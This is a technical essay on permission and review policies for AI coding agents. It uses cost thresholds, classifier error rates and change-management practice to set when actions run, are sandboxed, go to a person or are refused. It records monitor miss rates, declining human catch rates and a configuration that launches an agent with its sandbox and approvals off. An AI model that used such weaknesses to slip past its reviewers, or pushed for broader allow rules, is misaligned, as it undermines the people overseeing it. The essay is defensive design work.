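Once Defender had classified Bad Rabbit, it could recognise every later copy by its hash. But about 96% of the malware files that Defender blocked in 2017 had appeared only once, on a single computer, so they had no earlier copy to match. Antivirus software therefore mostly has to recognise new files by their resemblance to old ones, and a model reviewer similarly has to judge actions it has never encountered.

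The more important difference is that ransomware is bad for practically everyone who runs it, while an agent's action may be right for one user and wrong for another. Data from other companies can't establish whether this developer wanted the old address table deleted. A harness can reuse facts about code, such as which files a script with a certain hash changed last time, though the script may behave differently in another setting. But it shouldn't treat one user's permission as evidence of what another user wants.

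Antivirus companies can also learn from the first victims and protect the rest. The web service has only one live customer database, so a verdict that arrives 14 minutes after the migration is too late to protect it. Every check on an action like that has to finish before the action starts.

Sandboxing also adds much less overhead for an agent. Defender's sandbox comes late because it runs an extra copy of a file only to study it. An agent has to run its tests anyway, and running them in a container adds little delay. It therefore makes sense to put the sandbox before the model reviewer, which can then assess the observed effects, as CAPER's reviewer does.

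### An order for the release

For the web-service release, the checks could run in this order:

1. The harness applies hard denials, then exact rules that can certify an action. This takes milliseconds.
2. The harness looks up facts that the agent might get wrong, such as the real address of a database, the owner of a branch or the age of a package. This usually takes less than a second.
3. If the action can run in containment, the harness runs it there and records its effects.
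4. A model reviewer reads the request, the action and any recorded effects. This takes a few seconds.
5. A person decides, which may take minutes or hours.

An action leaves the sequence as soon as a check with the authority to do so has settled it.

| Action | Route through the checks |
| --- | --- |
| Read the configuration file | A path rule allows it, after a scan for secrets. |
| Edit source code | An exact rule allows it if the path is inside the project and the quoted text matches. |
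| Run the project's tests | No rule can certify them, so they run in the sandbox, and the reviewer reads the effects before the harness keeps the results. |
| Push a branch | A lookup confirms that the branch is the agent's own, and a rule allows the push. Any other branch goes to the reviewer, then to a person if the request doesn't clearly cover it. |
| Migrate the live database | The harness confirms the target and rehearses the migration on a copy. The reviewer looks for reasons to refuse, and the developer decides. |

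If the tests need a new package, the harness can refuse versions less than three days old unless they fix a known security problem.

This order limits the work that checking takes, but it isn't always the fastest. Defender's cloud models run in parallel because a user is waiting for the answer. The migration rehearsal can likewise run alongside the tests, so its results are ready by the time the developer has to decide.

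## Setting the thresholds from the cost of errors

Whoever sets Defender's blocking threshold, which Bad Rabbit fell just below, has to decide how many harmless files are worth blocking to stop one piece of ransomware. A team writing an agent's policy faces the same kind of choice between routes, and it can work out the thresholds from rough estimates of how bad each error would be.

### The expected cost of each route

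Let *p* be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, and *L* the loss if a harmful action takes effect. Let *c* be the burden of asking a person, in time and interruption, and *m* the share of harmful actions that the person wrongly approves. Containment adds overhead *k* and leaves a share *r* of the loss. A harmless action is worth *v* to the user, who loses that value if the policy refuses it.

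| Route | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| Run at once | *pL* |
| Run in containment | *k* + *prL* |
| Ask | *c* + *pmL* |
| Refuse | (1 − *p*)*v* |

The policy should pick the route with the lowest expected cost. Running beats asking when *pL* is less than *c* + *pmL*, which rearranges to:

*p* < *c* / ((1 − *m*)*L*)

The top of the fraction is the burden of asking a question, and the bottom is the loss the question prevents if the action is harmful. Suppose *c* is 1 and *L* is 10,000, so the harm is as bad as 10,000 interruptions. If people catch 90% of harmful actions, running the action is better than asking only when *p* is below 1 in 9,000, so being 99% sure that the action is harmless is far from enough.

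The next table applies the costs to the web-service release, using invented estimates. The assumptions are that a question costs 1, containment costs 0.1 and leaves 5% of the loss, and people miss 10% of harmful actions. In the last row, the migration fails halfway and the agent proposes to wipe the live database and start again.

| Action | *p* | *L* | *v* | Run | Contain | Ask | Refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
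| Edit source code | 1 in 100 | 5 | 20 | **0.05** | 0.10 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Run the project's tests | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 2 | **0.2** | 1.2 | 20 |
| Migrate the live database | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | Not possible | **11** | 495 |
| Reset the live database | 1 in 2 | 10,000 | 500 | 5,000 | Not possible | 501 | **250** |

The edit is ten times as likely to be harmful as the tests, yet it runs immediately because little is at stake. The estimates can be quite rough without changing the routes. For example, the migration would still go to a person if its *p* were ten times smaller.

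The value *v* depends on what happens after a refusal. Anthropic says in its account of auto mode that a false block requires only a single retry, because the agent usually finds another path. *v* is then the loss from that retry, which may be far less than the value of the whole task. The formula for asking also leaves out harmless actions that people refuse by mistake. If they refuse a share *n* of them, asking adds a further loss of (1 − *p*)*nv*.

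### From Chow's rule to three routes

The idea of assigning a penalty to abstention comes from pattern recognition. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits it to a 1970 paper by Chow, who studied classifiers that may decline to answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule for when a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and declining has a penalty of *c*. The classifier should decline whenever the probability of its most likely answer is at most 1 − *c*. For example, if the penalty for declining is 0.1, it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

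Chow's rule is a special case of the comparison between running and asking. If *L* is 1 and the person never errs, the threshold above becomes *p* < *c*. But it treats all wrong answers as equally bad, which doesn't suit agents.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies a version with unequal costs to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20, and refusing a clear one costs 4. Asking costs 1 if the instruction is clear and 2 if it is unsafe, because a person who insists may get the robot to carry it out anyway. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should act when it is more than 18/19 (about 95%) sure that the instruction is clear, refuse when it is less than 40% sure, and ask in between.

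In tests on household instructions, this system's average loss was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for a model without the gate and two prompting methods. One of those methods told the model what each error would cost, but it still did worse than the system, which used the costs in a calculation. The system executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions. However, it needed 11 model outputs per decision instead of one, and in new settings its advantage was statistically significant in only about half of the comparisons.

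### When people catch little

At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the threshold for a loss of 10,000 rises from 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 1,360, so actions more than six times as risky would run without human approval. This seems perverse, because the policy would require less review when reviewers are worse.

The threshold moves because asking has become less useful, while the risk of running has not changed. For the migration in the table, asking a person who catches 90% of errors costs 11, asking one who catches 13.6% costs about 87, and running it unreviewed costs 100. Without a careful reviewer, both choices are bad. A tested backup that cuts the loss from 10,000 to 500 would reduce the cost of running unreviewed to 5, which is less than the cost of careful review without the backup. Using both the backup and careful review would cost 1.5.

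When reviewers are poor, it is therefore better to work on backups, narrower credentials and containment than to let more actions run without approval under the existing safeguards.

Low catch rates also make refusing more attractive. Asking beats refusing when *p* is below (*v* − *c*) / (*mL* + *v*). For an action worth 20 with a possible loss of 10,000, a careful person is worth asking when *p* is between 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 54. For a person who catches 13.6%, the range shrinks to between 1 in 1,360 and 1 in 456. It disappears when the catch rate falls to about 5%, roughly the rate testers managed after 50 or more prompts. The policy should then choose between running the action and refusing it, without asking the person.

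### Most flags are false when harm is rare

*p* can't be observed directly. It has to be inferred from flags raised by a model reviewer or some other check, and what a flag implies about *p* depends on how rare harmful actions are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through this problem for software that detects break-ins, using the example of a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even if the software flags every record from an intrusion and only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, only about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it flags 1 in 1,000 harmless records, about 2% are real. Axelsson expected people to stop responding well before the share of real alarms fell that low. He cited studies of industrial control rooms, which suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm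 once half of its warnings are false.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. The table below applies the error rates Anthropic published for auto mode, first with both stages and then with the more cautious first stage alone. It assumes a person spends two minutes on each flagged action.

| | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Flags | Harmful actions flagged | Review time |
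| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 48 | 8 | 1.6 hours |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 858 | 9 | 28.6 hours |

About one flag in six is correct with both stages, compared with about one in 90 with the first stage alone. The cautious setting catches one more harmful action and takes 27 more hours. If that action would be as bad as 10,000 interruptions and the reviewer catches 90% of harm, the 810 extra questions are worth asking.

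The catch rate probably won't stay at 90% when a person has to review 858 flags. If fatigue explains why the catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from 17% to 5% over a session, a person reviewing 48 flags would stop about 1.4 of the harmful actions, and a person reviewing 858 would stop about 0.5. The cautious setting would then prevent less harm and take 18 times as much work.

With both stages, a flagged action has about a 17% chance of being harmful. For an action worth 20 with a possible loss of 10,000, that is far above the range where asking makes sense, so the policy should refuse. This supports auto mode's practice of blocking flagged actions without asking the user, provided the agent can usually find another way. For a migration worth 500, asking a careful person is better than refusing, even after a flag.

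In this example, an action that auto mode doesn't flag still has about a 1 in 5,900 chance of being harmful. That is above the 1 in 9,000 threshold for an action with a possible loss of 10,000, so such an action should go to a careful person even when the model reviewer has found nothing wrong. The vast majority of actions have a much smaller possible loss and can run.

False blocks also add up over a long session. The 55% chance of at least one false block in 200 harmless actions, given earlier, is 1 − 0.996^200. The first stage alone would average 17 false blocks over the same 200 actions. To keep the chance of any false block below 10%, the false-positive rate would have to be below about 1 in 1,900.

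### Limited reviewer time

A person who can spare an hour a day can answer 30 two-minute requests. Beyond that, each new request delays another, so *c* rises. This can change the threshold substantially. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has diagnosed a fault and can either attempt a repair or ask a person who gives the right answer 80% of the time. A wrong repair wastes 10 units. If a question costs 1 unit, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 82% sure of its diagnosis. If a question costs 6, it should ask only when it is less than 24% sure, and if a question costs 10, it should never ask.

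In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study several agents that share one person. Each agent can ask that person a question, search existing records for the answer, or get on with work that doesn't depend on it. They prove that no rule can be optimal if it ranks each agent's question without considering the other waiting questions. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules.

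Some of their results are useful even without the full method. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because the person can answer while the agent continues. It should also withdraw a question if it finds the answer first. But their model assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it suits requests for missing information better than requests to approve dangerous actions.

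In the simple formula, a higher *c* raises the level of risk at which an action may still run, so a policy that updated *c* automatically would let riskier actions through whenever the reviewer was busy. The policy should instead treat waiting as a separate option with its own cost. If the developer is in a meeting, the migration can wait an hour, and the release will be an hour late.

### Safety Sentry's adjustable threshold

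In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to choose between execute, ask and refuse for each action. The model reads the user's task, the earlier steps, the proposed action and any stored notes about the user's preferences, and assigns a probability to each of the three answers.

If "refuse" is the most probable answer, the system refuses. Otherwise, it divides the probability of "execute" by the combined probability of "execute" and "ask". If the result is at least as high as a threshold, τ (tau), the system runs the action. If not, it asks the user. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for execute, 0.3 for ask and 0.1 for refuse give a result of 0.67, so the system would run the action if τ were 0.65 and ask if τ were 0.68. An operator can make the same model more or less cautious by changing τ, without retraining it.

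Chen and colleagues measure errors on both sides of this boundary. The over-ask rate is the share of actions that should have run but led to a question, and the under-ask rate is the share that should have led to a question but ran. With τ at 0.68, the rates were 5.05% and 4.96%. On an email service that the model had not seen in training, they rose to 16.5% and 7.7%.

These rates come from a test set in which only 38% of actions should have run without a question, a much lower proportion than in everyday coding. If 980 of 1,000 actions should run without a question and 20 need one, an over-ask rate of 5% would produce about 49 needless questions and at most 20 useful ones. The rate for the unseen email service would produce about 162 needless questions.

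The choice of τ also implies a judgement about costs. If the model's probabilities are accurate, running an action that needed a question costs *U*, and asking a needless question costs *c*, then the best value of τ is *U* / (*U* + *c*). A τ of 0.68 is therefore right for someone who considers the first mistake about twice as bad as the second. Chen and colleagues found higher balanced values for riskier services, such as 0.78 for a password manager, but even that implies a ratio of only 3.5 to 1. For a ratio of 100 to 1, τ should be 0.99. They chose the balanced values by minimising the sum of the two error rates, so a team shouldn't adopt them without considering its own costs.

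### KnowNo's calibrated threshold

Another approach is to choose an acceptable failure rate and use past examples to find the threshold that achieves it. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, do this in a system called KnowNo. In one example, a person asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

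1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for "none of these".
2. The model gives each option a confidence score.
3. The system keeps every option whose score is above a threshold.
4. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold using example scenarios in which the researchers know the right answer. For a target success rate of 85%, the right answer's score must clear the threshold in slightly more than 85% of the examples, to allow for the limited sample. In the simplest version with 400 examples, it clears the threshold in 341, one more than 85% of them. If new scenarios resemble the examples, the right answer will be among the remaining options at least 85% of the time.

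The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, because the threshold adjusts and the robot asks more often. In a kitchen test with an 85% target, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of trials with a stronger model and 86% with a weaker one. In a multi-step food-sorting test with a 75% target, the robot completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help, but it asked at least once in 92% of the trials.

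The guarantee depends on assumptions that are hard to meet with coding agents. New scenarios must come from the same distribution as the examples, and a new project or an attacker can break that condition. The text given to the model must describe everything relevant, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step. The person must also answer correctly. If people approve most of the dangerous actions they see, asking them won't achieve the guaranteed success rate.

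The guarantee also counts all failures equally. An 85% success rate could mean that the robot sometimes picks the wrong plastic bowl, or that it sometimes puts metal in the microwave.

Very low failure rates need a lot of examples too. With *N* examples, the simplest version can't guarantee a failure rate below 1 in *N* + 1 unless it keeps every option and always asks. A target of 1 in 9,000 would therefore take at least 8,999 examples. Ren and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours to label 400 single-step examples, so 8,999 would take about 34 hours at that rate. That is feasible for a common type of action, but a team would have to repeat the labelling whenever the work changed substantially.

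### Where the arithmetic fails

The cost formulas need calibrated probabilities, which means that about 1% of the actions given a 1% chance of harm are harmful. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

Model reviewers often can't distinguish finely enough between levels of risk. Derner's system partly relies on asking a model the same question ten times and counting the answers. The answers are often unanimous, and a unanimous vote can't distinguish a 1 in 100 risk from a 1 in 9,000 risk. For two of the six model setups, a version that used only the vote never carried out a clear instruction. Adding graded scores for ambiguity and risk fixed the problem. For a coding agent, how often a type of action has gone wrong is probably a better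 estimate of *p* than a confidence figure from the model.

Those counts can also mislead. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, Samani and Atkeson (2026) point out that a system learns the outcomes only of the outputs it uses or checks. If a policy stops checking a type of action because it has been reliable, nobody will notice when it becomes less reliable. They recommend continuing to check a random sample and re-estimating the rates after the model changes.

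The formulas also treat each action separately, although later actions can build on earlier mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accounts for this by having the expected harm of an unreviewed action rise with the share of actions that go unreviewed. In its model, the best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed when that harm starts at about a third of the cost of a review, but only 8% when it starts at 80% of the cost. The exact figures depend on an assumed rate of spread, but they show how quickly the best policy can change when errors compound.

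Thresholds are also hard to set when a loss has no clear upper limit. As *L* grows, the threshold for running approaches zero, and no realistic estimate of *p* can be that precise. Two actions can also have the same expected cost but very different worst cases. A 1 in 100 chance of losing 500 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 50,000 both have an expected cost of 5, but the second might bankrupt a small company. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) therefore lets an action proceed only if its expected loss is low and the probability of a loss above a set size is also below a limit. A team could limit the chance of any loss over 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, which would stop the second action but not the first.

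An attacker can adapt to the threshold, so *p* is no longer a stable frequency. Auto mode's miss rate on synthetic attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety company, was 12% before Anthropic strengthened the classifier and 7% afterward. Neither figure predicts the miss rate against someone who studies the new version. Error rates also vary without an attacker. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because the classifier doesn't review some file edits.

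Correlated errors make a second check less useful than its average performance suggests. If people review only actions that the model has already cleared, the formula should use their catch rate on those actions, which was about 5% among Anthropic's testers, instead of the overall 13.6%. This raises the threshold for asking them to about 1 in 520 for a loss of 10,000. Replacing the person with a second model doesn't necessarily help. In a study of molecule design that Samani and Atkeson cite, every model tested made the same kind of error, so giving some models more weight than others couldn't correct it.

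### When to use a hard denial instead

An agent needs permission to act however confident it is, so meeting a confidence threshold can't by itself justify an action. Under the rules in *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an agent whose authorisation is unknown may not act on outside systems but may still ask for authorisation. A hard denial is appropriate when the team already knows it would refuse authorisation.

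A hard denial also makes sense when the possible loss is enormous and refusing costs little. Suppose an agent wants to free up disk space by deleting every backup of the customer database. If the loss is 10 million and the space is worth 20, running the deletion is better than refusing it only if the probability of harm is below 1 in 500,000. Asking a person who catches 90% of harm is better than refusing only if the probability is below about 1 in 53,000. Nobody could show that the probability is that low. If the company does need to delete the backups, someone can do it outside the policy.

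Irreversibility alone isn't enough reason to forbid an action. The migration is hard to reverse, but the release depends on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a rule that suits such cases. The agent must ask a person if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the action exceeds a spending limit. Any one condition is enough, so high confidence never exempts an irreversible action from review.

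A hard denial has to be narrow enough for ordinary software to enforce it exactly. Safety Sentry's "refuse" answer doesn't meet this standard, because the model refused only about 93% of the actions it should have. In the release example, the harness could instead give the agent a database account that can add and remove tables but can't delete the whole database.

Denying an action can be better than asking a person to approve it, even when the estimates could justify asking. The proposed reset of the live database is an example. Under the estimates in the earlier table, asking a careful person would be better than refusing if the probability of harm fell from one in two to below one in three. A recent, tested backup might lower it that far. But the agent has just failed at the migration, and its account of the database may be wrong. The developer should check the backup and carry out the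 recovery without the agent.

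## Moving actions between tiers: lessons from change management

A policy's thresholds reflect what the team knew about each type of action when it set them. The team may want to stop reviewing pushes after an agent has pushed a few hundred branches without trouble, and to resume reviews after an accident. IT departments have made similar decisions for decades about changes to live systems, such as a new server setting or a database upgrade. Many follow ITIL, a set of practices that the British government first published in the 1980s.

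### Standard, normal and emergency changes

ITIL divides changes into three classes. A standard change is low-risk, well understood and documented. The IT department has approved the procedure in advance, so staff can carry it out without asking. Each normal change needs its own assessment and authorisation, from someone whose seniority depends on the risk. An emergency change has to happen as soon as possible, for example to end an outage or close a security hole. The department shortens the assessment, often lets a smaller group approve the change, and reviews it afterwards.

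A normal change can become a standard change after someone writes down the procedure, including how to test and reverse it, and the usual authority assesses the procedure as a whole. Staff don't have to repeat that assessment unless the procedure changes. Many departments also want the change to succeed several times under normal review first.

| ITIL class | Equivalent for an agent | Example from the release |
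| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | An allow rule for a narrowly defined action | Push to the agent's own branch |
| Normal | Review of each action by a model or a person | Migrate the live database |
| Emergency | A short-lived permission that a person grants during an incident | Restore the previous version of a failing service |

Standard changes are the hardest to carry over to agents. A technician following a written procedure does nearly the same thing each time, but an agent writes new commands each time, and even the same test command may run code that the agent has just rewritten. An allow rule should therefore cover only what stays the same. For example, a rule that lets an agent run tests should require a container with no network, so that someone can assess the procedure once even though the code changes.

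### What outside approval boards achieve

Large departments have traditionally sent normal changes to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists from outside the team that wants the change. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, studied these boards in a survey of software teams. Its report, *Accelerate* (2019), compares a clear, lightweight approval process with a heavyweight one, in which an outside board or a senior manager must approve significant changes.

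Respondents whose organisations had the heavyweight process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. According to the *State of DevOps Report*, low performers take months to put a change into production and 46% to 60% of their changes fail, while the best teams deploy many times a day with a failure rate below 15%. Because the low-performer category combines speed and failures, DORA also tested failures separately, and found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer of them. Its data did support the idea that extra approvals slow teams down, so they release larger batches less often and more of those releases fail.

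This survey evidence can't show that the boards caused the poor results. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so some teams may have acquired boards because of their bad records. That would produce the same correlation even if the boards did no harm. Another possible explanation is that banks and hospitals have both strict approval rules and old systems that are hard to change.

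Other evidence also suggests that boards do little good, but it doesn't settle whether they do harm. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a separate survey in which sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability or the failure rate. Effective change management as a whole did correlate strongly with availability, so the finding doesn't justify dropping control. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* says that Britain's financial regulator found boards largely ineffective as a control. The regulator's own report noted that boards had approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed. As with permission prompts, a high approval rate alone doesn't show that the reviewers were careless.

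DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends review by a teammate, automated tests, and extra scrutiny only for high-risk changes. It warns against treating all changes equally, because people then have no attention left for the few that need it. This supports having the developer and the database's owner, rather than a central security desk, judge the migration.

### New sign-off rules at Amazon

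At least one large company has added human review after incidents linked to AI tools, though accounts differ on what it added. In December 2025, a disruption hit an Amazon cloud service that tracks customers' spending. The Financial Times attributed it to an AI coding agent, but Amazon blamed a misconfigured role that gave broader access than intended. Amazon said it had since introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, though The Stack noted that it hadn't specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

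Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing this requirement. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

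There is better support for stricter controls on changes to critical systems. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites internal documents in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* puts the number of systems at about 335 and describes the measures as temporary. The importance of the system is a more useful dividing line than whether AI wrote the code, because it applies whoever makes the mistake. A rule about AI-written code would have missed the wiki incident.

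### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Some companies have stopped all changes during busy periods such as the week of Black Friday. Meta used to do this too. At first a release team made the decision, and later Meta froze files that experts had marked as risky. The second method also stopped harmless changes, such as a new comment in a risky file. Meta now gives each code change a Diff Risk Score, an estimate of how likely it is to cause a serious fault in production, and holds back only the riskiest changes.

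In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on past changes. They compared the statistical model then in use, which used facts such as the number of files changed and the author's experience with them, with language models that also read the code. The last column below is calculated by applying the best language model's published improvement to the older model's results.

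| Changes held back | Used for | Serious faults caught, older model | Serious faults caught, best language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riskiest 5% | Weekends | 18.7% | About 26% |
| Riskiest 10% | Periods of medium impact on users | 27.9% | About 42% |
| Riskiest 50% | Periods of high impact, such as Black Friday | 84.6% | About 89% |

Holding back changes at random would catch 5%, 10% and 50% of the faults, so the score does much better than chance. Even with the best model, about 11% of the serious faults came from the half of the changes it rated safer. Those changes were roughly a fifth as likely as the average change to cause a serious fault, which is a good reason to review them less but doesn't prove that any of them is safe.

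A developer whose change scores too high can revise it, wait until the period ends, or ask a manager to approve it for one of several standard reasons. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that during a major event in 2024 the company released more than 10,000 changes that a full freeze would have blocked, with minimal impact on production. By then Meta had 19 uses for its risk tools.

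A newer use of risk scores adds review instead of removing it. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues) reports a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. The intervention combined an extra reviewer who had relevant experience with a warning that change authors could bypass by giving a reason. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk line rose by 9.56%, and processing took 0.45% longer. The risk score is a model's estimate and the trial didn't measure incidents, so we don't know whether the extra reviewer prevented any.

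Amazon's Prime Video has tested a similar model. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that the service's freezes block every change, although only about 5% of changes cause incidents. On past data, the model caught 78.8% of the risky changes, and 92.6% of its flags were correct. If the test data had the same 5% rate, the model would flag about 43 of 1,000 changes and miss about 11 risky ones. The team still planned to run it silently during live events before relying on it, which is a sensible step for any new route that skips review.

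### How an automated change earns less review

Meta also lets some changes go live with no human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR, which treats automated changes differently depending on their source.

If a tool makes the same mechanical edit everywhere, such as replacing an old function name, Meta can approve the tool once and let its changes through, which is close to ITIL's standard change. When a language model writes the edits, each one can differ, so every change must pass fixed checks, a risk-score limit and a model reviewer. The reviewer must give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10, and any sign of risk sends the change to a person.

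Much of the AI-written work comes from "runbooks", which are stored instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. Each runbook has its own record, and must meet several conditions over the previous 60 days:

- none of its changes caused a production incident;
- people rejected few of its changes, and engineers later reversed few of them;
- enough of its changes went live to make the record meaningful.

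A new runbook's changes qualify only if they are among the safest 20% by risk score. Changes from a runbook with a strong record can qualify if they are among the safest 50%. Daily limits range from 10 to 2,000 changes. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that touch sensitive areas. Approved changes wait for a set period during which a person can still reject them.

RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, but this is weak evidence of the review's quality, because RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't causal. They also conclude that relaxing a limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50% did no harm, but they don't publish incident rates from before and after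 they relaxed it.

### How many clean runs are enough

Adams and colleagues don't give the minimum number of changes a runbook needs, but a calculation can set one. If each run has a probability *p* of doing harm and the runs are independent, the probability of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If all *n* runs are clean, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

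The strongest claim that 300 clean runs support is that the harm rate is below 1%. After a single clean run, the strongest supported claim is that the rate is below 95%.

A team can combine this with the cost threshold for running an action without asking. The next table again assumes that a question costs 1 and that people catch 90% of harmful actions. The agent can run an action without asking only if the upper bound, not just the best estimate, is below the threshold.

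| Loss if the action does harm | Highest acceptable harm rate | Clean runs needed | Time at 20 runs a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 90 | 270 | 2 weeks |
| 2,000 | 1 in 1,800 | 5,400 | 9 months |
| 10,000 | 1 in 9,000 | 27,000 | 3.7 years |

A push to the agent's own branch could plausibly qualify for promotion in this way. A live migration that happens once a week would take about 500 years to qualify. If the team wants some migrations to skip review, it needs another kind of evidence, such as a checker's confirmation that a migration only adds an empty column.

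The runs used in this calculation should cover different projects and tasks, because three hundred runs of one script on the same files may be little better than a single observation. The record also has to include proposals that a reviewer refused as dangerous. Otherwise it measures how safe the agent is under review, which promotion removes. If people notice only half of the harm, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

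Restarting the count after each failure is also risky, because a harmful action can eventually pass by chance. An action with a true harm rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of 300 clean runs in a row, and about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten separate attempts. RADAR's 60-day window has a milder version of this weakness, because older incidents drop out of the record unless Meta has put the runbook on its permanent list.

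The volume of changes matters too. A runbook that releases 50 changes a day without incident would have 3,000 clean runs after 60 days, which supports a harm rate below 0.1%. If Meta then raised the limit to 2,000 changes a day, a rate just under 0.1% could still mean about two incidents a day.

### CrowdStrike and the updates that skipped staging

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers two kinds of update. New versions of its program went out in stages, and customers could stay a version or two behind. Small data files, which told the program what suspicious behaviour to look for, went to all customers at once to protect them quickly against new attacks.

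On 19 July, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. But many affected machines crashed every time they started, before they could receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

The file used 21 input values, while the program supplied only 20. An automated validator should have caught the mismatch but was itself faulty. According to CrowdStrike's review, the company had also relied on tests from March and on four earlier files of the same type, which had worked. By the exact formula, four clean releases support only a failure rate below 53%. These four also couldn't have revealed the problem, because none of them used the 21st value.

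Staged release would have limited the damage even with the same faulty validator, because the first few machines would have crashed before the rest received the file. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for these updates. The case also shows the danger of giving a whole class of changes an easier route because it looks minor. Meta likewise says configuration changes are a large cause of its production incidents, after code changes.

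For agents, the equivalent of a small data file is a new allow rule, a changed instruction file or an updated tool description that a company sends to every agent. A team could try such a change in one project, then in a tenth of its projects, and expand further only if nothing goes wrong. Promotion can work the same way, with an action first skipping review in only one project and under a daily limit.

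### Promotion in practice

Most promotions in coding agents happen without any of this. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand as of June 2026, and the share was rising by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It doesn't specify whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, so the share of active users with a very broad rule could be about 48% or about 24%.

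A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with prompts bypassed entirely. Giri and Raina report about half that rate for Kiro, 13.4%, but their figure comes from one week of Amazon's internal data, so the gap may reflect the users more than the products. OpenAI hasn't published a comparable figure for Codex. Besides the users who allowed every Python command, Trębacz and colleagues found a configuration file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts a second copy of the agent with its approvals and sandbox turned off.

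People write such rules because of approval fatigue, but also because the products make it too easy. The "Don't ask again" option appears in the middle of a task, often after one successful run, and the resulting permission can outlast the project. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* suggests a better arrangement for changes to agents. A small change in a prompt's wording goes through after automated tests, a new tool requires a colleague's review, and an increase in autonomy needs approval from both a technical lead and a business owner.

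By that standard, a permanent allow rule deserves more scrutiny than any single action it covers. Two approvers would be excessive for one developer's own machine. A harness could instead limit "don't ask again" to the current session, then suggest a narrow permanent rule once its log supports one. The harness should base that suggestion on the log rather than on the agent's recommendation, because the agent benefits from fewer interruptions.

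### Demotion, expiry and emergencies

Teams should promote actions slowly but demote them immediately. After serious harm, the team should suspend the allow rule for every agent that uses it, then look for the cause. After minor harm, it can recalculate the upper bound on the harm rate instead. One harmful run raises that bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so an action that needed 5,400 clean runs would now need about 8,500 runs in total.

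A change in the procedure should also end the permission, as it does under ITIL. A new script version, a different credential or target, and a new model behind the agent all count as changes. Starting over after every model update would be impractical for common actions, so the team could replay a sample of past requests with the new model, compare its proposals with the old ones, and restore the permission only where they match.

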